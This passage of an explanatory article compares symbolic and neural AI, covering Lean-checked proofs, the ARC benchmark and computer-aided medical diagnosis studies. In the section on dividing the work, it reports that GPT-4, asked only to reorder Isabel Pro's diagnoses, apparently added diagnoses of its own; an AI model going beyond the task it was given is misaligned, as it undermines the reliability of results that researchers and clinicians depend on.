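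The lead paper does this with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof is instead based on counting solutions, called monopoles, to certain equations, and it passed a public build. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that the Khovanov argument had no Lean proof yet. Morrison, who had helped develop the tools used in that argument, set up a public project to write one.

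Lean thus verified that at least one exotic sphere exists. It had not checked the lead paper's argument or the companion papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. Neither GeekRadar nor Morrison reports that Lean helped the model find any of the arguments.

Certifying human proofs has also become much faster. Grigori Perelman's proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was under 70 pages long, and John Morgan and Gang Tian needed a book of more than 500 pages to set out the details. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI agents translated the proof into Lean, with most of the work done within half a month.

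### What the kernel can't check

An accepted Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. It doesn't establish that the statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, gives an easy example. Someone might write it like this, with N, p and q as natural numbers:

```
for every N there are primes p and q, both greater than N,
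with p ≠ q and q - p ≤ 2
```

This statement contains a mistake, though it looks right because two different primes greater than 2 must differ by at least 2. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean defines 5 − 11 as 0, and any two large primes satisfy the condition if q is the smaller one. The formal statement therefore follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the kernel would rightly accept that proof. Someone has to notice the mistake before they can fix it by replacing the last condition with q = p + 2.

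For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small, because experts had already vetted the formal statement and included it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The joint statement in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that the volunteers confirmed:

- The formal statement is correct.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the vetted statement. Two separate tools compared them.
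- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

A proof can also rest on illegitimate assumptions. For example, an author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and derive it in one step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore records which axioms the main theorems use, and they are only Lean's three standard ones. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the library.

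A disproof can mislead if the formal version of the conjecture is too broad, because an object that mathematicians never had in mind may refute it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) examined OpenAI's December files for this problem. The formal counterexample must be a smooth four-dimensional space that is continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere, which is what mathematicians mean by an exotic sphere. The group also searched almost 328,000 lines for "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step, and found none in the proof.

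With these checks, nobody has to follow 17 million lines, and experts can concentrate on a short statement and the definitions behind it, where their judgement is most useful. A contract lawyer using a solver cannot narrow the review this way, because every clause of the translation is open to dispute.

But symbolic reasoning originally appealed to people partly because they could read it, and that advantage largely disappears at this size. Reading the Riemann library at one line a second, without a break, would take about 197 days. Alpöge expects people to be able to simplify the proof considerably. Until they do, mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true without fully understanding why.

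Prose proofs have the opposite problem. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted someone else's draft proof, written without AI, of a more general version of the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using several AI models reported problems in it. Language models can evidently be useful critics, but the draft could still have contained a mistake if they had found none.

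### Rules from a handful of examples

In all of these problems, the rules of deduction are known in advance. ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, tests whether a system can work out a rule for itself. François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each task shows between two and six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and asks for the result of the same change on a new grid. Here is an invented task, much easier than the real ones, with numbers for colours:

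```
Example 1            Example 2
0 3 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      5 0 0  →  0 0 0
0 0 0     0 3 0      0 0 0     5 0 0
```

The first example fits several rules, such as "turn the grid upside down", "move the coloured square down two places" and "drop the square to the bottom". Of these, only the last also fits the second example, where turning the grid over would leave the square in the middle row and moving it down two places would push it off the grid.

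Every ARC task has its own rule, so a programmer can't write them all in advance, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary training. The tasks rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, leaves out tasks that brute-force search could solve, and its tasks usually combine two or more rules. Most people can solve most tasks, and a typical attempt takes a little over two minutes.

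In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a program called AlexNot that attempts these tasks without a neural network. It looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Shortness matters because a program that stored every answer would also fit the examples, but it would be longer and useless on the new grid. Hand-written pattern-matchers for ideas like movement and counting guide AlexNot's evolutionary search towards promising programs, and a person can read the rule it finds.

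AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, a score of 13.33%. Each task took 30 seconds on a processor and cost $0.000035. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues had reported a score of only 3% for OpenAI's o3. A purely symbolic program can therefore infer some unfamiliar rules, including on a test where a leading reasoning model had scored poorly a year or so earlier.

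AlexNot also worked well in combination with a neural system. Case and Danger paired it with NVARC, which had won the 2025 ARC contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They report that this was better than either system alone, which makes sense if the two tend to solve different tasks. Adding AlexNot also costs almost nothing. Case and Danger present the program as a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

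The strongest models are now far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Its lead over AlexNot is much too large for the choice of tasks to explain, but the two scores are not strictly comparable. Anyone can study the public tasks while designing a system, whereas the contest hides its 240 other evaluation tasks to prevent this. NVARC's contest entry also had to run on limited hardware, so its developers could not simply use a larger model.

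The two systems also start with very different knowledge. AlexNot has the concepts its developers wrote into it, while Astra has whatever it learned from an enormous amount of training data, which may include published ARC tasks and discussions of their solutions. A high score on unfamiliar tasks is still impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra could learn so well from a few examples if it had started with as little knowledge as AlexNot.

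The score also doesn't show whether Astra used code. A model could write a program for each rule it thinks of, run it on the examples and discard the programs that fail. It would then be a hybrid that searches for programs much as AlexNot does, but with better guesses. It could also work entirely in its chain of thought. The test setup can affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made up of small interactive games, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

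## Which approach diagnoses disease better?

Neither approach has proved clearly better at diagnosis. The results depend heavily on who enters a patient's findings into the program and how. McCarthy took the standard example of brittleness from medicine, where researchers have compared computers with doctors since the early 1970s. A program can check a proof or a delivery plan, but confirming a diagnosis may take an operation, a genetic test or months of waiting.

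### Seven causes of abdominal pain

Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds, England, had an early success with a statistical program that diagnosed sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' rule to choose between "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause, and six diseases, including appendicitis and a perforated ulcer.

Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program's probabilities came from patient records. The group left out any symptom or sign that doctors interpreted too differently. When the group tried doctors' estimates instead of probabilities from the records, performance fell significantly. MYCIN's certainty factors were mostly estimates of that kind.

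In 1971 the group tested the program on 304 patients at one Leeds hospital. It used the findings of a registrar, a doctor in specialist training, and the surgeons did not see its answers. The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. It correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis six times, compared with 27 times for the senior doctors.

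Of the program's 25 failures, eight were patients whose condition, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, was outside its seven categories. The program divided all of the probability among those categories, so it could not indicate that none of them applied. People therefore had to decide which patients were suitable. A later Leeds study, *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977), started with 1,537 patients and excluded 341, for instance because the pain had lasted more than a week or came from another identifiable condition.

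### The same program in other hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial with 16,737 patients in eight centres. The program's first choice was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where it ran and the final diagnosis was known. The results were below the original ones, which Adams and colleagues thought was understandable because more junior doctors were now examining the patients.

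Those doctors' first diagnosis was right 45.6% of the time before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. But the system came with a paper form that listed what to ask and examine. In hospitals that tested the parts separately, the form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%, so the form accounted for more than half of the gain. Sutton (1989) concluded in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that the program lacked "common sense", was less accurate than clinicians, and deserved less attention than the forms and the feedback to doctors.

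Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, found the same problem with many such tools. They compared diagnostic odds ratios, which divide the odds of a positive result in people with the disease by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 8.2 times as high when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed as when they tested it elsewhere. For example, a tool that correctly classifies 90% of people with the disease and 90% of those without it has a ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. Dividing that by 8.2 gives about 9.9, the ratio of a tool that correctly classifies about 76% of each group. Developers who evaluated their own tools also got better results than independent evaluators did.

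According to Hasman, the Leeds program was hard to move to other hospitals because they receive different mixes of patients, which changes the prior probabilities, and because their doctors used the same terms differently, which could make the program dangerous. Attempts to widen its scope, for example to gynaecological disorders, did not succeed. It also took about five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 a day. Of seven English health districts that tried the system in 1987, only two still used it routinely after 12 months (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*).

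Although its numbers came from data, the program was brittle in several of the same ways as expert systems. It covered a narrow field, could not detect cases outside it, and was hard to extend.

### Profiles instead of rules

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, covers far more of medicine. It holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases, with numbers for how strongly each finding counts for or against each disease, and ranks the diseases by how well they explain the patient's findings. Its makers call it an expert system, but it does not chain if-then rules as MYCIN did.

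In a simplified example with invented weights, the profile for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, gives 5 points for severe chest pain, 3 for high blood pressure and −6 for pain that has lasted for weeks. A patient with all three findings scores 2, so any disease that scores 3 or more ranks higher. People maintain DXplain's profiles, but the program ranks diseases by weighing evidence, so a good result for DXplain supports the use of curated knowledge more than the use of rules.

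*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with two language models from early 2024, GPT-4 in ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5. The 36 difficult test cases had never been published, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses for each case, and the table shows how often the list included the right one.

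| System | Anywhere, with laboratory results | Anywhere, without them | In the first five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% | 39% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 42% | 36% |
| Gemini | 58% | 39% | 22% |

With laboratory results, DXplain led ChatGPT by only three patients, and none of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain's own laboratory ran the study, and all 36 diagnoses were in its knowledge base. DXplain also had more human help. Three doctors read each case and marked the findings, then two DXplain team members who did not know the diagnoses matched the findings to the program's vocabulary. The language models worked from the original text. When DXplain received only the findings that doctors considered relevant, which is how people currently use it, its score with laboratory results fell to 64%, the same as ChatGPT's.

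The systems often missed different cases. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the right diagnosis for 27 of the 36 patients, and at least one language model listed it for six of the other nine. Together they covered 33 patients, though a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions for each.

### Did coding the cases favour Exomiser?

In a much larger test, a program built on curated knowledge clearly outperformed language models. Genetics laboratories use the program, Exomiser, to find the cause of rare inherited diseases. It normally analyses a patient's DNA as well, but it can also work only from signs and symptoms, coded in a standard vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, ran it this way on 5,213 published cases of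 378 diseases. Exomiser ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of seven language models. The right diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions in 58.5% of cases for Exomiser and 36.8% for o1-preview.

The authors include developers of Exomiser, and the input suited their program. The collection did not include the original clinical descriptions, so the language models received a short text that software had assembled from the codes.

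Coding can discard a lot of information. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a language model, RaDaR, and tested it on patients' records. At one Beijing hospital, RaDaR included the right diagnosis in its first five suggestions for 66.9% of patients when given the full text and for 35.1% when given only coded findings. The drops were similar at two other hospitals. The loss may have been smaller in Reese and colleagues' test, because experts had coded those cases by hand and RaDaR was designed for ordinary text. Still, a drop this large could more than account for Exomiser's lead.

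Exomiser may have had another advantage. Curators use published case reports to write disease profiles, so the same report can supply both a test case and part of the profile used to diagnose it. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using a different profile-matching program. The program's accuracy on the rarest diseases was 25.6% after findings that rested only on the patient's own case report were removed, and as low as 5.2% under a stricter control. The language models could also have benefited if published reports were in their training data.

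Reese and colleagues showed that Exomiser made better use of coded findings than the language models of 2024 did, but not that it would beat a model that read the doctors' notes.

### Newer models on similar cases

Jiang and colleagues tested newer models on 2,000 cases from a later version of the same collection. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct diagnosis first, with diseases divided at a prevalence of one in 100,000 people.

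| System | More common diseases | Rarer diseases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues' matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% |

DeepSeek's lead over Exomiser is not a fair comparison because Exomiser had to name the right gene, while the other systems only had to name the disease. DeepSeek also returned no usable answer for about a tenth of the rarer cases, mostly harder ones, and the table leaves those out. Comparisons within each row are more informative, and they show that language models lose much of their accuracy on rarer diseases while the matching program loses little. One plausible reason is that a rare disease appears in few texts but can still have a full profile. A larger model with more reasoning closed most of the gap, and the difference between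 DeepSeek and the matching program on rarer diseases was not statistically significant. The test did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

RaDaR and Exomiser may be about equally accurate on Reese and colleagues' cases. RaDaR included the right diagnosis in its first five suggestions 48.2% of the time, and in the original test Exomiser included it in its first three 46.3% of the time. Exomiser's 35.5% counts only the cases where it ranked the right diagnosis first, so it is not comparable with RaDaR's 48.2%.

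### Dividing the work

The simplest medical hybrid has a conventional program propose diagnoses and a language model reorder them. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 201 cases with Isabel Pro, a commercial diagnostic program. Isabel alone listed the right diagnosis in its first ten suggestions in 65.0% of cases, and GPT-4 alone did so in 68.7%. When GPT-4 reordered Isabel's list, the right diagnosis was in the first ten in 72.0% of cases.

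That gain is small, and it is doubtful because GPT-4 probably added diagnoses, which it was not supposed to do. The right diagnosis appeared in 186 of the reordered lists but only 175 of Isabel's own, and reordering alone can't cause that difference. GPT-4's rankings were also inconsistent. In four repeat runs, the right diagnosis kept the same rank in only about 40% of cases, although the overall score barely changed.

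*LA-MARRVEL* describes a similar arrangement for finding the gene that causes a disease. Language models alone ranked the right gene first in about 12% to 15% of cases. Exomiser did better, and a language model that reordered a conventional program's candidate genes did best.

Hybrids that use DNA are more accurate still, because the DNA rules out most candidates. *RareCollab* (2026) reports that a system built around a language model found the cause 20% to 27% more often than Exomiser did, depending on how many suggestions counted. Another hybrid, DiagAI, combines a trained model that estimates how damaging a genetic variant is, a score for how well the symptoms match, and hand-written rules about inheritance. DiagAI's shortlist contained the responsible variant for 94.9% of 196 kidney patients with a confirmed genetic diagnosis, according to *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity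 Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization*. Exomiser is also much more accurate when it uses DNA. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 4,877 diagnosed patients in which it ranked the right gene first 82.6% of the time.

A hybrid can also do worse than a language model alone. DeepRare is a group of language-model agents that work with coded findings and consult diagnostic tools and databases. Chen and colleagues found that RaDaR, reading the full records, outperformed DeepRare by 21 to 35 percentage points at three hospitals. They had built RaDaR and could not reproduce two parts of DeepRare, so the true difference may be smaller. But when they examined individual cases, they found that DeepRare did worse partly because it extracted findings wrongly or lost important details in coding them. Hybrids for contracts and logic problems also often failed when extracting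 or coding information.

Feldman and colleagues want a language model to do this translation for DXplain, which would save doctors the work of entering findings. Their preliminary work suggests that it can do so reliably, but they give no figures.

### When the right disease is not on the list

DXplain and Exomiser can suggest only diseases in their knowledge bases, while a language model can name any disease in its training data. Any of these systems may fail to detect that the right answer is missing. The tests hardly examine this problem, because DXplain had a profile for every diagnosis in Feldman and colleagues' study, and every patient in Jiang and colleagues' sample had a disease on the matching program's list.

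Jiang and colleagues studied when to trust a program's first suggestion. With Exomiser, a wide gap between the first and second scores is a useful sign. In the 10% of rarer cases with the widest gaps, its first suggestion was right 29.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% overall. But a wide gap shows only that one candidate fits better than the others, and all of them may be wrong. When the researchers removed correct answers from the list in two non-diagnostic tasks, the gap was usually a poor guide to whether a correct answer remained.

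Small language models remained badly overconfident about rarer diseases. Confident answers can also mislead doctors. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to use the internet either alone or with RaDaR, and 76 finished the trial. Physicians with RaDaR diagnosed 49.4% of their cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for those without it. But when physicians with RaDaR were wrong, they reported high confidence 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% for those without it. McCarthy thought MYCIN was acceptable if its user had common sense and knew the program's limits. This result suggests that a persuasive program can weaken that safeguard.

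### Keeping the knowledge current

DXplain's team maintains its disease profiles by hand. Two of its nine misses came from faults in the profiles: one profile lacked a relevant blood finding, and the profile for aortic dissection counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against that diagnosis. Once somebody notices a fault like these, they can correct it by editing one entry. Isabel's publisher updates the system's reference data monthly. The Leeds program needed records of new patients, ideally from each hospital that used it.

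Developers update a language model by training it on new text, but they still need curators. About two-thirds of RaDaR's training cases were fictional patients, which GPT-4o wrote from two expert-maintained databases of rare diseases and their symptoms. In an experiment, a smaller model trained only on fictional cases did about as well as one trained on real cases (39.1% and 37.6%). Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are still missing from RaDaR's training data because nobody had recorded their symptoms in a form the developers could use.
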